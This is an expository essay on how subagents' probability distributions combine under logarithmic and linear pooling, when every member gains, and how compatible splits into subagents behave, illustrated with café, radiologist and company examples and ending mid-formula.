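A member gains if pooling tends to raise the probability of outcomes it values and lower the probability of the others. In the evening example, the logarithmic pool multiplies the ambitious subagent's probability of its favourite outcome, working until midnight, by 0.39 and its probability of its least favourite, resting all evening, by 6.25. The covariance is −0.71. The same formula works with any other welfare function in place of log Pᵢ.

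If welfare is the log score, the gap also splits into three terms. Writing log Pᵢ as log P − log(P/Pᵢ) and averaging under the pool gives −H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ). The member's expected score alone is −H(Pᵢ), so

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H(Pᵢ) is the member's own uncertainty. A member with a spread-out distribution often gets outcomes it thought unlikely, so it scores poorly alone and has more to gain. H(P) is the pool's uncertainty, which lowers the member's score in the group. The divergence is the further loss from the mismatch between the pool and the member. For the ambitious subagent, the three terms give 0.78 − 1.04 − 0.45 = −0.71, as before.

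A member gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than the member's by more than the divergence. Since a divergence is never negative, the pool must be more concentrated than the member is. That isn't enough by itself, because the pool could be concentrated on outcomes that the member dislikes.

In the LessWrong post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, johnswentworth (2021) uses the same decomposition to describe any expected-utility maximiser as trying to make the world more predictable and more like a particular model. If the world's entropy is fixed, only the resemblance to the model matters. A pool exactly as uncertain as a group member can therefore never benefit that member, because the gap is then minus the divergence.

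The uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy, and Lee and colleagues prove that no member gains when outcomes follow it. The gap for a member R is −KL(R‖U) − KL(U‖R), where U is the uniform distribution. This is negative unless R is also uniform, so opposing members who cancel each other out completely all lose.

Using the expected log score as welfare rewards concentration. If welfare were minus the divergence, no pool could improve on a member's own distribution. Some people do seem to choose as if welfare were minus the divergence. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) point out in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* that subjects in experiments often choose an option with a 10% chance of reward about 10% of the time, even when another option has a 90% chance. Whether a member gains therefore depends heavily on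 the definition of gain, and the main objection to the log-score definition concerns groups in which everyone gains by becoming more certain.

### Two outcomes

Suppose the only outcomes are A and B. A member gives A the probability xᵢ, and the pool gives it x. Pooling moves x − xᵢ of probability from B to A, and each unit moved is worth log xᵢ − log(1 − xᵢ) to the member. The gap is therefore

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log [xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)].

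The logarithm is the member's log odds for A, which measure how strongly it prefers A to B. They are positive if xᵢ is above one half and negative if it is below.

The logarithmic pool averages log odds. Dividing the pool's probability for A by its probability for B cancels the rescaling factor Z, which leaves

log [x/(1 − x)] = β₁ log [x₁/(1 − x₁)] + … + βₙ log [xₙ/(1 − xₙ)].

Log odds increase with probability, so if every weight is positive and the members' probabilities differ, x lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.

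For example, Ines and Tom own a café and decide each Sunday whether to open. Alone, Ines would open on 60% of Sundays and Tom on 90%. Their odds of opening are 1.5 and 9, and with equal weights the pool's odds are √(1.5 × 9) = 3.67, or a probability of 0.786.

| | Own probability of opening | Change under the pool | Log odds of opening | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.600 | +0.186 | 0.405 | +0.075 |
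| Tom | 0.900 | −0.114 | 2.197 | −0.250 |

The gaps are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Ines mildly prefers opening, and she gains because the café opens more often than it would under her own probabilities. Tom strongly prefers opening, and he loses because it opens less often than it would under his. The pool's entropy is 0.52, below Ines's 0.67 but above Tom's 0.33, so Tom could not have gained.

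Lee and colleagues prove that no pair of distinct members can avoid such a loss, whatever positive weights they use. If both prefer the same outcome, the member with the milder preference gains and the other loses. If they prefer different outcomes, both lose, because the average gives each member's preferred outcome a lower probability than that member does. A member with a probability of exactly one half doesn't care which outcome occurs and has a gap of zero, but the other member still loses because the average is closer to one half than its own probability.

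The paper states the theorem for two members and later applies it to groups of any size. To extend it, we need to consider only the members with the lowest and highest probabilities for A. Pooling raises the lowest member's probability for A, so that member avoids a loss only if its original probability is at least one half. Pooling lowers the highest member's probability, so that member avoids a loss only if its original probability is at most one half. Both conditions cannot hold, because the highest probability is greater than the lowest, so at least one of the two members loses, however many others there are.

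The only property of the logarithmic pool this argument uses is that the pooled probability lies between the members' probabilities. It therefore also covers the linear pool, but not multiplicative pooling, which can give a probability more extreme than any member's. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) applies multiplicative pooling, corrected for shared public information, to AI agents with independent private signals.

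If the public information gives even odds, Ines's and Tom's odds multiply to 13.5, and the probability of opening becomes 0.93. Ines gains 0.134 and Tom gains 0.068, so the group is strictly unanimous even with only two outcomes. For drives or owners, the rule sums utilities instead of averaging them, so each new member with the same leaning makes the group more single-minded. If two members had opposed preferences, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the rule would return one half and each would lose 0.42.

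### The linear pool

Adding outcomes does not help a group that pools linearly. Lee and colleagues prove this by adding up the gaps, each multiplied by the member's weight. By the entropy identity, the total is

Σ βᵢΔᵢ = [Σ βᵢH(Pᵢ) − H(P)] − Σ βᵢ KL(P‖Pᵢ).

Entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of different distributions has more entropy than they have on average. A sample from the mixture carries the uncertainty within each member's distribution, plus uncertainty about which one applies. The bracket is therefore negative unless all the members have the same distribution. The remaining term subtracts divergences, which cannot be negative, so the total is negative too. If every gap were zero or more, the total would be as well, so at least one member must lose.

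The bracket equals −Σ βᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖P), so the weighted loss is the members' average divergence from the pool plus the pool's average divergence from the members. In the example of the ambitious and tired subagents, these two averages are 0.32 and 0.51 under the linear pool, and each subagent loses their sum, 0.83. Under the logarithmic pool, each loses 0.71.

The theorem needs every weight to be positive. If Tom has all the weight, the café opens on 90% of Sundays, Tom's gap is zero, and Ines gains 0.12. Nobody loses, but Ines has no influence on the decision.

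The linear pool might fail only because the log score suits the logarithmic pool. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* pairs the logarithmic pool with the log score and the linear pool with the quadratic score, under which a forecast P scores 2P(o) − Σ P(k)² when outcome o occurs. Both scores are proper, meaning they reward honest reporting.

The impossibility holds for every strictly proper score. If outcomes follow the linear pool, no member's distribution has a higher expected score than the pool's. The expected score of an honest forecast is also a convex function of the forecast, so the pool's expected score under its own distribution cannot exceed the weighted average of the members' expected scores under theirs, and members therefore lose on average. With the quadratic score and equal weights, Ines gains 0.06 from the linear pool and Tom loses 0.24.

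### Is random dictatorship the reason?

Lee and colleagues explain the theorem by noting that the linear pool is equivalent to random dictatorship, where a lottery decides who rules. If one member's preferences are strongly opposed to the others', the others suffer badly whenever the lottery picks that member. A member's gap under the linear pool is indeed the weighted average of its gaps under each possible dictator, and its gap is zero when it is the dictator.

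Opposed preferences can make the loss large. The ambitious subagent loses 1.66 if the tired subagent rules, so an even chance of this gives it an expected loss of 0.83. But the theorem doesn't require opposed preferences. Ines and Tom both prefer to open, and Tom still loses 0.66 if Ines rules, because she opens less often than he would. Ines gains 0.12 if Tom rules.

This asymmetry holds in general. Member i's gap under member j's rule is H(Pᵢ) − H(Pⱼ) − KL(Pⱼ‖Pᵢ), and member j's gap under member i's rule has the same two entropies with opposite signs. When the two gaps are added, the entropies cancel:

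−KL(Pⱼ‖Pᵢ) − KL(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ).

Any gain one member gets from being ruled by another is smaller than the other's loss from being ruled by the first. The lottery weights both effects equally, by βᵢβⱼ, so the total over all pairs is negative. This is a second proof of the linear-pool theorem, and it shows that any disagreement is enough to make some member lose.

The comparison with random dictatorship concerns what happens, not how accurate a forecast is. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* shows that the logarithmic pool's log score beats the average score of a randomly chosen expert by the same amount whatever the outcome. In the evening example, that amount is 0.45. The linear pool beats the same average by 0.75 if the evening is all work or all rest, and matches it if the evening is mixed. Someone who announces the linear pool therefore never scores worse than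 a randomly chosen expert does on average, even though every subagent would be worse off if evenings followed that pool.

### Other welfare functions, payments and packages

Both theorems tie each member's welfare to its own distribution. Lee and colleagues show that everyone can gain if beliefs and welfare are separate, even with two outcomes. Suppose two friends prefer different films, and each is 90% sure they will see the other's favorite. Their logarithmic pool raises the probability of each friend's favorite from 10% to 50%, so both have positive gaps. If the probabilities are read as beliefs, though, the friends have only become more hopeful.

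The theorems also exclude compensation between members. If Ines has a weight of 0.1 and Tom 0.9, the café opens on 88% of Sundays under the logarithmic pool. Ines gains 0.115 and Tom loses 0.038. If they could transfer welfare one for one, Ines could give Tom 0.05 and both would be better off. A transfer could also benefit both under the linear pool, where Ines would gain 0.109 and Tom would lose 0.066. The total in the linear-pool theorem is still negative because Tom's loss has nine times the weight of Ines's gain. With equal weights, Ines's gain would be too small to cover Tom's loss under either pool. The theorems also leave out bets between members, which can benefit both sides when their beliefs differ.

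The two-outcome theorem applies to one yes-or-no question at a time. If Ines and Tom also have to decide whether to serve dinner, there are four possible outcomes, and the theorem no longer rules out a logarithmic pool in which both gain.

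## Three or more outcomes: a group in which every member gains

Ines and Tom can both gain by deciding about opening and dinner together, but only if their preferences are strong. If each treats the two decisions as independent, the logarithmic pool over the four outcomes is the product of the pools for the two decisions, and each owner's welfare gap is the sum of their gaps on the two decisions. On opening alone, Ines assigned a probability of 60% and gained 0.075, while Tom assigned 90% and lost 0.250. If Ines assigns 90% and Tom 60% on dinner, each gains 0.075 on one decision and loses 0.250 on the other, so each loses 0.175 overall. If the two probabilities are instead 95% and 99.9%, the owner with the milder preference on each decision gains 0.126 and the other loses 0.043, so each gains 0.083 overall.

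Three outcomes are enough for every member to gain. Lee and colleagues prove that for any group of two or more members, and any weighting that doesn't give one member all the weight, some distributions make the group strictly unanimous under the logarithmic pool.

### A shared favourite and private exceptions

Suppose the café serves one of three menus each Saturday. Both owners have equal weight and strongly favour the usual menu. Ines occasionally likes to serve curry, which Tom almost rules out, and Tom occasionally likes to serve pizza, which Ines almost rules out.

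| | Usual menu | Curry | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Tom | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |

Under the logarithmic pool, each owner gains about 0.129. The usual menu is worth −0.11 to Ines, curry −2.30 and pizza −6.91. Pooling moves 0.089 of her probability away from curry. Of this, 0.079 goes to the usual menu, for a gain of 0.1740, and 0.010 goes to pizza, for a loss of 0.0455. Her net gain is 0.1285, and Tom's is the same by symmetry.

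In the gap identity, Ines's own entropy is 0.333, the pool's entropy is 0.120 and the divergence is 0.084. She gains because the pool's entropy is 0.213 lower than hers, which is more than the divergence.

The linear pool keeps the probability of the usual menu at 0.899 and only redistributes the remaining probability among the exceptions. Ines gets pizza on 5% of Saturdays instead of 0.1%, and each owner loses 0.228.

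The gain depends on how strongly each owner vetoes the other's dish. If each gave the other's dish a probability of 1% instead of 0.1%, and lowered the probability of the usual menu to match, the gain would fall to 0.042.

The general construction extends this pattern to n members, with one default outcome and a private outcome for each member. Each member gives its own private outcome a small probability ε, every other member's private outcome a far smaller probability εⁿ⁺¹, and the default the rest. The menu example is the case with n = 2 and ε = 0.1.

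With equal weights, the pool's unscaled probability for a private outcome is the geometric average of one factor ε and n − 1 factors εⁿ⁺¹, which works out at εⁿ. A member's private outcome therefore falls from ε to roughly εⁿ, and nearly all the difference goes to the default. For small ε, each member's gap is approximately

(ε − n²εⁿ) log (1/ε).

The first term is the gain from replacing the member's own exception with the default. The second is the loss from the private outcomes that remain in the pool, most of which the member scores very low. As ε shrinks, εⁿ shrinks much faster than ε, so the gain exceeds the loss when ε is small enough.

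With two members, ε does not have to be tiny. Each member gains 0.038 when ε is 0.2 but loses 0.029 when ε is 0.25.

### Unequal weights and larger groups

The same construction works for unequal weights, but ε may have to be much smaller. If Ines has a weight of 0.9 and Tom 0.1, the distributions in the table leave Tom 0.22 worse off, because the group now serves curry on 6.5% of Saturdays. With ε = 0.001, Ines gains 0.005 and Tom gains 0.002. In Lee and colleagues' proof, how small ε must be therefore depends on the weights.

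The construction needs n + 1 outcomes for n members, but by the theorem three are enough for any number of members. We can form larger groups with only three outcomes by copying the members of a two-member group. Suppose the café has four owners, two with Ines's distribution and two with Tom's, each with a weight of one quarter. The pool is the same as before, and each owner gains 0.129.

Every owner can also gain when the number of owners is odd. With two copies of Ines and one of Tom, all equally weighted, each Ines gains 0.141 and Tom gains 0.057. For other weights, one can divide the members into two camps and make ε small enough for the camps' total weights. The copies don't have to be exact, because the gaps vary continuously with the members' distributions and stay positive after a slight change.

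The members here have a fairly modest amount in common. They already agree on what should usually happen, and each stops the others from making exceptions. The composite pursues the shared aim more consistently than any member does alone.

### The answer depends on the list of outcomes

Suppose the café's bookkeeper records only whether it served the usual menu. Ines and Tom now have the same distribution, 0.899 for "usual" and 0.101 for "something else". Their pool is that same distribution, so each gap is zero and the group is no longer strictly unanimous.

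The result changes when the same Saturdays are described differently. The table compares four descriptions, with the owners' probabilities merged or split before pooling. In the last description, the usual menu comes with either soup or salad. Ines gives the soup version 0.8 and the salad version 0.099, while Tom gives the soup version 0.099 and the salad version 0.8.

| Outcomes on the list | Ines's gap | Tom's gap |
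|---|---|---|
| Usual menu; anything else | 0 | 0 |
| Curry; anything else | +0.197 | −0.065 |
| Usual menu; curry; pizza | +0.129 | +0.129 |
| Usual with soup; usual with salad; curry; pizza | −0.738 | −0.738 |

Describing the outcomes in more detail can therefore create unanimity or destroy it. Both owners gain when "something else" is split into curry and pizza, because this reveals a disagreement about unlikely outcomes, but they both lose when splitting the usual menu reveals that they disagree about what happens most of the time.

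Merging outcomes after pooling gives another answer because the logarithmic pool lacks the marginalisation property. The pooled probability of the usual menu would remain 0.978, and each owner would gain 0.173 by the bookkeeper's two-outcome list.

The claim that Ines and Tom form a single agent is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which outcomes count as different. A language model's vocabulary provides a list of outcomes for each step, but that list may not suit the question. For example, it may treat "color" and "colour" as different outcomes. Two components that disagreed only about spelling could then fail the test at a step where one of these words was likely, although few people would call that a conflict of aims.

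### Members that no weights can reconcile

Some groups cannot be strictly unanimous under any weights. Lee and colleagues prove this with n members and n outcomes. Each member gives its own favourite outcome probability 1 − ε, where ε is below one half, and splits the remaining ε evenly among the other outcomes.

There is a short direct proof. Such a member cares only about whether its favourite occurs, since it gives all the other outcomes the same score. If the composite gives member i's favourite the probability P(i), the welfare gap is

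Δᵢ = [P(i) − (1 − ε)] log [(1 − ε)(n − 1)/ε].

The logarithm is positive because the favourite is more likely than any other outcome. The member therefore gains only if P(i) is greater than 1 − ε, which is more than one half. Two outcomes cannot both have a probability above one half, so at most one member can gain. The argument does not depend on how the composite arrived at its probabilities, so no other pooling rule would help.

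With the logarithmic pool and positive weights, even that one member loses. Let r = (1 − ε)(n − 1)/ε, the ratio of a member's probability for its favourite to its probability for any other outcome. The member gives its favourite a probability of r/(r + n − 1). The pool gives outcome i a probability proportional to r raised to the power βᵢ. This term is less than r, and the terms for the other n − 1 outcomes are each more than one, so the pool always gives a member's favourite a lower probability than the member does.

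For example, three siblings inherit a house. One wants to sell it, another to rent it out and the third to live in it. Each gives their preferred option a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. With equal weights, the three options become equally likely and each sibling loses 1.64. If the sibling who wants to sell has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the probability of selling is 0.79. That sibling still loses 0.32, and the others lose 2.30 each.

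Lee and colleagues instead add up the members' gaps, multiplied by their weights, and show that the total becomes very negative as ε approaches zero. How small ε has to be depends on the weights, because the total is close to zero if one member has almost all the weight. Their appendix therefore states the theorem only for weights above a fixed positive bound, while the main text states it for all positive weights. The direct proof needs no such bound and works for every ε below one half, so it proves the stronger version in the main text.

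These members are incompatible because of both what they value and what they expect. In another theorem, Lee and colleagues use similarly peaked distributions but arrange the members in a circle, where each values only the outcome the next member considers most likely. Pooling with equal weights then makes every outcome equally likely, which raises the probability of the outcome each member values, so every member gains.

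Members with different favourites can be compatible, even if welfare is the log score. Suppose Ines and Tom are planning a holiday. Ines gives hiking 45%, a lake 40% and cycling 15%. Tom gives museums 45%, the lake 40% and opera 15%. Each also gives one chance in a million to each of the other's two options besides the lake, with a tiny adjustment so that the total is one. Their equally weighted logarithmic pool puts 99.5% on the lake, and each gains 0.06 in welfare.

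The lake suits both members because its log score, −0.92 for each, is better than the −1.01 each would average alone under its own distribution. But the probability of each one's favourite, which scores −0.80, has fallen from 45% to less than 0.2%, so it is debatable whether both have gained.

### What the gap compares

The main objection to the welfare gap is clearest when the distributions represent beliefs. Suppose two radiologists examining a scan both assign a probability of 0.899 to a shadow being harmless. The first assigns 0.1 to disease A and 0.001 to disease B, and the second assigns the reverse. These are the same numbers as in the menu example, so the logarithmic pool assigns "harmless" a probability of 0.978, and both radiologists have a gap of +0.129.

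Neither radiologist should welcome this. They agree that there is about a 10% chance of disease, but the pool lowers it to 2% because they disagree about which disease it would be. The first radiologist expects to score −0.333 by reporting her own probabilities and −0.476 by reporting the pool's. Because the log score rewards honest reporting, a member judging by its own beliefs never expects the pool's forecast to score better than its own.

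The gap compares the radiologist's expected score for the same forecast in two worlds, one that follows the pool and one that follows her own probabilities. It is positive because the pool's world is more predictable and usually produces the outcome she thinks most likely. But combining two opinions does not change what is on the scan, so it does not improve her forecast's actual score.

A member's gap is also largest when the composite is certain of that member's favourite outcome, because the gap is an average of the member's log scores plus a constant. Ines would gain 0.226 from a composite that served the usual menu every Saturday, compared with 0.129 from the pool. She could get the same gain without Tom by always serving that menu herself. A positive gap therefore doesn't show that the benefit comes from cooperation.

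### The reply from goals

Lee and colleagues' main reply is the goal reading, on which a member's distribution represents what it wants and governs what it does. Joining a group then actually changes what happens, so comparing the results with one fixed utility function is ordinary decision theory. It no longer matters that the two expectations use different distributions.

This answers the radiologist objection, but a member would gain even more, by its own utility, if it always chose its favourite outcome. The ambitious subagent would do this by working until midnight every evening. Ines gets −0.333 by following her own distribution and −0.204 from the pool, but she would get −0.106 by serving the usual menu every Saturday. No composite can improve on a member that already maximises its own utility, so strict unanimity requires members who do not maximise theirs when left alone.

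Millidge and colleagues simulated an agent that could adjust its expected distribution of outcomes, and gave it a desired distribution with two humps. When the agent maximised expected log-probability under the desired distribution, its expected distribution became a very sharp peak at the desired distribution's highest point. When it instead minimised the divergence from the desired distribution, it reproduced both humps almost exactly.

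The welfare gap differs from the expected log-probability only by a constant, so it measures welfare by the maximiser's objective. But agents that sample from their own distributions are matchers. Unanimous gain is possible only because of this mismatch, since no group could make members better off if they were consistently maximisers or consistently matchers.

Millidge and colleagues note that maximising and matching coincide when the desired distribution is extremely peaked. The gain in the two-member construction shrinks in the same limit, from 0.129 when ε is 0.1 to 0.044 when ε is 0.01 and 0.007 when ε is 0.001.

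The appropriate objective depends on why a member spreads its probability. Suppose Ines always wants the usual menu but sometimes serves curry on impulse and regrets it. Tom's near-veto then protects her from her lapses, and it seems fair to call the result a gain. This is probably the best case for the measure, and it resembles how people use friends or rules to keep to a plan.

But Ines might serve curry on one Saturday in ten to find out whether customers like it. Millidge and colleagues show that minimising the divergence favours a broad range of future observations, and so can lead an agent to seek information. They suggest that this exploration may make up for lost reward when the environment is complex or changing. The pool reduces curry to about one Saturday in ninety, which is a loss for an owner who values experimenting, even though it is a gain as measured by the welfare gap.

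### The reply from training

Lee and colleagues also defend the log score because it is the quantity that language model training increases, which makes it a natural choice for grading a model's predictions.

The score's use in training does not make it a natural measure of a member's welfare, because the same formula is maximized under different conditions in the two cases. During training, the text is fixed and the model's distribution changes, so the expected score is highest when the distribution matches the text. In the welfare gap, the member's distribution is fixed and the distribution of outcomes changes, and the expected score is highest when one outcome is certain.

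In the menu example, suppose a model learns from a long record of Saturdays that follow Ines's distribution. Its expected score is −0.333 if it predicts with her probabilities and −0.476 if it predicts with the pool's. Training would therefore push the model away from the pool, even though the pool is an improvement for Ines as measured by the welfare gap.

The standard training objective also scores the network's combined output, with no term for whether each component would have scored better in the group than alone. A network can therefore predict text well even if many of its components have negative gaps. This makes the reply from goals the stronger of the two, provided that members behave like people with lapses and not like forecasters or explorers.

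Training may still produce components with positive gaps as a side effect. Ren, Lee and Kondor, in *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, looked for them in three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They divided each network's components into groups and called a division feasible if no group had a negative gap, a slightly weaker condition than strict unanimity. They tried random divisions and also searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far.

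Random divisions were often feasible in Llama, rarely in Pythia and never in Gemma. The search found a feasible division in all but one of the trained configurations. When Ren and colleagues scrambled the networks' parameters while preserving their overall spread, feasible divisions became much harder to find by either method. The gap therefore depends on some structure that networks acquire in training, not only on the formula.

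Ren and colleagues leave open whether that structure consists of subagents or of some more general coherence. The menu example suggests how it could be general coherence, since components that agree on the likely next word and disagree only about unlikely ones can all have positive gaps, even if none of them has a goal.

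## Splitting a member into subagents of its own

Ines and Tom run the café together, but Ines is also a composite of competing drives, and the café could join a traders' association. A theory that applies at every scale has to describe all of these in the same way. It should be recursive, meaning that the same pooling rule works at every level and that replacing a member with its own parts leaves the composite unchanged.

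The second part fails if the person and the household use different pooling rules. Suppose the person with the ambitious and tired subagents plans the evening with a flatmate who gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. The two people pool logarithmically with equal weights. If the person's own subagents pool linearly, the person's distribution is (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), and the household gives the mixed evening a probability of 0.33. An observer who pools the two subagents and the flatmate directly, with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, gets 0.41. The household's distribution therefore depends on whether the observer counts the person as one member or two.

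### Compatible splits

Suppose a member has distribution P₁ and weight β₁. A compatible split replaces it with subagents with distributions P₁₁, …, P₁ₘ and weights β₁₁, …, β₁ₘ that add up to β₁. The logarithmic pool of these distributions must equal P₁ when each is weighted by its subagent's share of the parent's weight, αⱼ = β₁ⱼ/β₁.

Lee and colleagues prove that a compatible split never changes the group's logarithmic pool. Before rescaling, the subagents contribute the factor

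P₁₁^β₁₁ × … × P₁ₘ^β₁ₘ = (P₁₁^α₁ × … × P₁ₘ^αₘ)^β₁.

The expression in brackets is P₁ times a constant, so the subagents together contribute the parent's P₁^β₁ times a constant. This constant is the same for every outcome, so the final rescaling removes it. In the household, the person's subagents pool logarithmically to (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), and the mixed evening gets probability 0.41 whether the household pool includes the person or the person's subagents.

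The linear pool is also invariant under splitting if the subagents pool linearly, because together they contribute β₁₁P₁₁ + … + β₁ₘP₁ₘ, which equals β₁P₁. This invariance is therefore no reason to prefer either pool to the other.

The simplest compatible split replaces a member with identical copies that divide its weight among them. A member's welfare gap depends only on its own distribution and the pool. Copying changes neither, so each copy has the same gap as the original, and no member loses after the split if none lost before it.

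A faction therefore gains no influence by presenting itself as several members, as long as those members split its original weight. If the café gave every owner an equal vote and Ines brought in a sister with the same tastes, the sisters would together hold two thirds of the weight, up from Ines's one half. The café would then serve curry on 2.3% of Saturdays instead of 1.1%.

### Every composite has endless decompositions

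We can also start with a composite and look for subagents that would produce it. Lee and colleagues prove that any strictly positive distribution is the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct subagents, all different from the composite. The result holds for any weights, as long as at least two are above zero.

For two subagents with positive weights, choose the second one's distribution Q freely, as long as it differs from the composite P, and solve for the first:

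P₁(o) = P(o)^(1/β₁) × Q(o)^(−β₂/β₁), rescaled to sum to one.

Raising P₁ to the power β₁ gives P divided by Q^β₂, up to a constant, and multiplying by the second subagent's factor Q^β₂ leaves P. With equal weights, the first subagent is P²/Q, rescaled. The table shows three pairs of equally weighted subagents, each of which pools to the evening distribution (0.25, 0.50, 0.25).

| First subagent | Second subagent | First one's welfare gap | Second one's welfare gap |
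|---|---|---|---|
| (0.64, 0.32, 0.04) | (0.04, 0.32, 0.64) | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) | (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.002, 0.798, 0.200) | −3.35 | −1.55 |

In the first pair, ambition conflicts with tiredness. In the second, two moderate subagents both prefer the mixed evening and differ only in how strongly. In the third, one subagent almost always wants to work until midnight. A person made up of any one of these pairs would spend evenings the same way.

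For larger numbers of subagents, all but one can be chosen freely, and the last is then set so that together they form the composite. The same method works if some subagents are fixed beforehand, for example if a psychologist insists that the ambitious subagent is one of the parts. Lee and colleagues show that adding at least two new subagents can always restore the composite. One would be enough, but the second makes it possible to keep all the subagents distinct.

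The subagent that makes up the difference may need extreme probabilities. If the ambitious subagent has a weight of 0.9, a single subagent with the remaining 0.1 can restore the evening distribution only by giving rest a probability above 99.999% and a full night of work about one chance in 70 billion. An observer with independent views about how extreme a drive can be could rule out this decomposition, but many others would remain. With k outcomes, a distribution has k − 1 free numbers, so two subagents have 2(k − 1) between them, and matching the composite fixes only half of these even if the observer knows the weights.

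The composite's own distribution can rule out a proposed subagent only if that subagent assigns zero probability to something the composite gives positive probability, because a zero from any subagent makes the composite's probability zero too (the veto effect). For example, a drive that absolutely forbids working until midnight cannot be part of someone who sometimes does it.

Watching the composite learn does not distinguish the three pairs in the table either. The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, so when every subagent receives the same evidence, the composite's new distribution depends only on its old one and the evidence. To tell the pairs apart, an observer has to interfere with the subagents or find other evidence about them. For example, if coffee suppressed tiredness for an evening, the remaining subagent would determine what the person did, and the three pairs would predict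 different behaviour.

The mathematics therefore cannot determine which subagents an agent really has. Lee and colleagues accept this limitation for language models, and note that the components in a decomposition need not correspond to any persona or circuit identifiable inside the network.

A criterion for subagents has to come from outside the theory of pooling. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports one that Richard Ngo suggested in conversation. Under this criterion, a part is a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. Tiredness would probably fail this test, and a firm's department would probably pass it. Applying the test requires evidence beyond a part's probabilities, because a probability distribution over evenings doesn't show whether its source is aware of anything.

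### A gain for the parent, a loss for its parts

A compatible split leaves the composite unchanged, but the subagents may fare quite differently from their parent. Suppose a company will launch a product in spring, summer or autumn. The design department gives these seasons probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The marketing department ranks them in the same order but has much stronger preferences, with probabilities proportional to the cubes of design's. The departments have equal weight, so the company's probabilities are proportional to the squares of design's.

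The design department consists of two equally weighted teams. Before rescaling, the cautious team's probability of a spring launch is a tenth of the department's, and the eager team's is ten times the department's. These factors cancel when the teams pool their probabilities, so the split is compatible.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Welfare gap in the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | |
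| Marketing department | 0.885 | 0.111 | 0.004 | −0.272 |
| Design department | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | +0.213 |
| Cautious design team | 0.130 | 0.652 | 0.217 | −0.835 |
| Eager design team | 0.938 | 0.047 | 0.016 | −0.471 |

The design department gains from joining the company, but both of its teams have negative gaps. Lee and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that a parent's benefit need not pass to its subagents. The parent gains because the company's distribution is a sharper version of its own. They then make one subagent's probability for a single outcome smaller and smaller. The composite still produces that outcome with the same probability, so the subagent's expected log score falls without limit. If the cautious team divided the probability of spring by a thousand instead of ten, it would lose 4.60.

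On average, though, the subagents do share the parent's gain when outcomes follow the composite's distribution rather than the parent's. The average of the subagents' log probabilities, weighted by their shares, equals the parent's log probability plus a constant, so this change in distribution changes the weighted average of their expected scores by exactly the parent's gap. When design joins marketing, the cautious team's expected score falls by 0.208 and the eager team's rises by 0.633, for an average rise of 0.213.

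Both teams still have negative gaps because the gap compares the company with acting alone, and they had already lost by sharing a department. Inside the design department, before it joins marketing, the cautious team loses 0.627 and the eager team 1.104. If Δ(P) is a member's gap when outcomes follow P, then for any compatible split

Σ αⱼ Δ₁ⱼ(P) = Δ₁(P) + Σ αⱼ Δ₁ⱼ(P₁).

The subagents' average gap in the whole group is the parent's gap plus the subagents' average gap inside the parent. A badly divided parent can gain from belonging to the group even when its subagents do not gain compared with acting alone.

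The marketing department also loses in this example, so the company was not unanimous before the split. Lee and colleagues add a corollary for unanimous groups, which says that there is always a compatible split that leaves the pool unchanged but gives one of the new subagents a negative gap. The café is unanimous, since each owner gains 0.129. Ines can be split into two equally weighted subagents whose pool is her own distribution over the usual menu, curry and pizza, (0.899, 0.100, 0.001). The first subagent has the distribution (0.471, 0.524, 0.005), so it would serve curry slightly more than half the time. The second has the distribution (0.989, 0.011, 0.0001) and almost always wants the usual menu. In the café, the first subagent loses 0.080 and the second loses 0.098.

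Requiring unanimity at both levels doesn't rule this out. If the subagents all gain inside the parent and the parent gains in the whole, the formula guarantees only that the subagents gain on average, so at least one of them gains but some may not.

For example, Ines and Tom are choosing a restaurant. Ines gives an Italian restaurant 60%, a Thai one 30% and a steakhouse 10%. Tom gives the Italian 30%, the Thai 60% and a sushi bar 10%. Ines gives the sushi bar one chance in 100,000, and Tom gives the steakhouse the same. As an equally weighted couple, they rarely end up at the steakhouse or the sushi bar, and each gains 0.026.

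Their friend Noor then joins them, with 25% on the Italian restaurant, 60% on the Thai and 15% on a burger bar. Noor gives the steakhouse and the sushi bar one chance in a million each, and Ines and Tom each give the burger bar the same chance (with tiny adjustments so that each person's probabilities sum to one). If the couple and Noor have equal weight, the couple gains 0.008 and Noor gains 0.082, so both levels are strictly unanimous. But Noor's preference makes the Thai restaurant much more likely than the Italian one, so Tom gains 0.109 while Ines loses 0.040.

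Lee and colleagues leave open which conditions preserve unanimity when a member is split. It survives in two easy cases, when the subagents are exact copies of their parent, or when the parent gains and the subagents are close enough to it. But every member has some compatible split in which a part loses, so no composite is unanimous across all possible subagents. Calling a group unanimous therefore requires specifying which subagents count, as well as which outcomes.

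### Kolmogorov and Nagumo on means

Mathematicians studied a version of the recursion requirement long before anyone applied it to agents. In 1930, Kolmogorov and Nagumo independently asked which functions M deserve to be called a mean of several numbers. Their answer assumes that:

- M is continuous, and raising any of the numbers raises M;
- the order of the numbers makes no difference;
- the mean of several equal numbers is that number;
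- replacing some of the numbers by copies of their own mean leaves the overall mean unchanged.

The only functions that satisfy all these conditions are the quasi-arithmetic means:

M(x₁, …, xₙ) = f⁻¹([f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)] / n),

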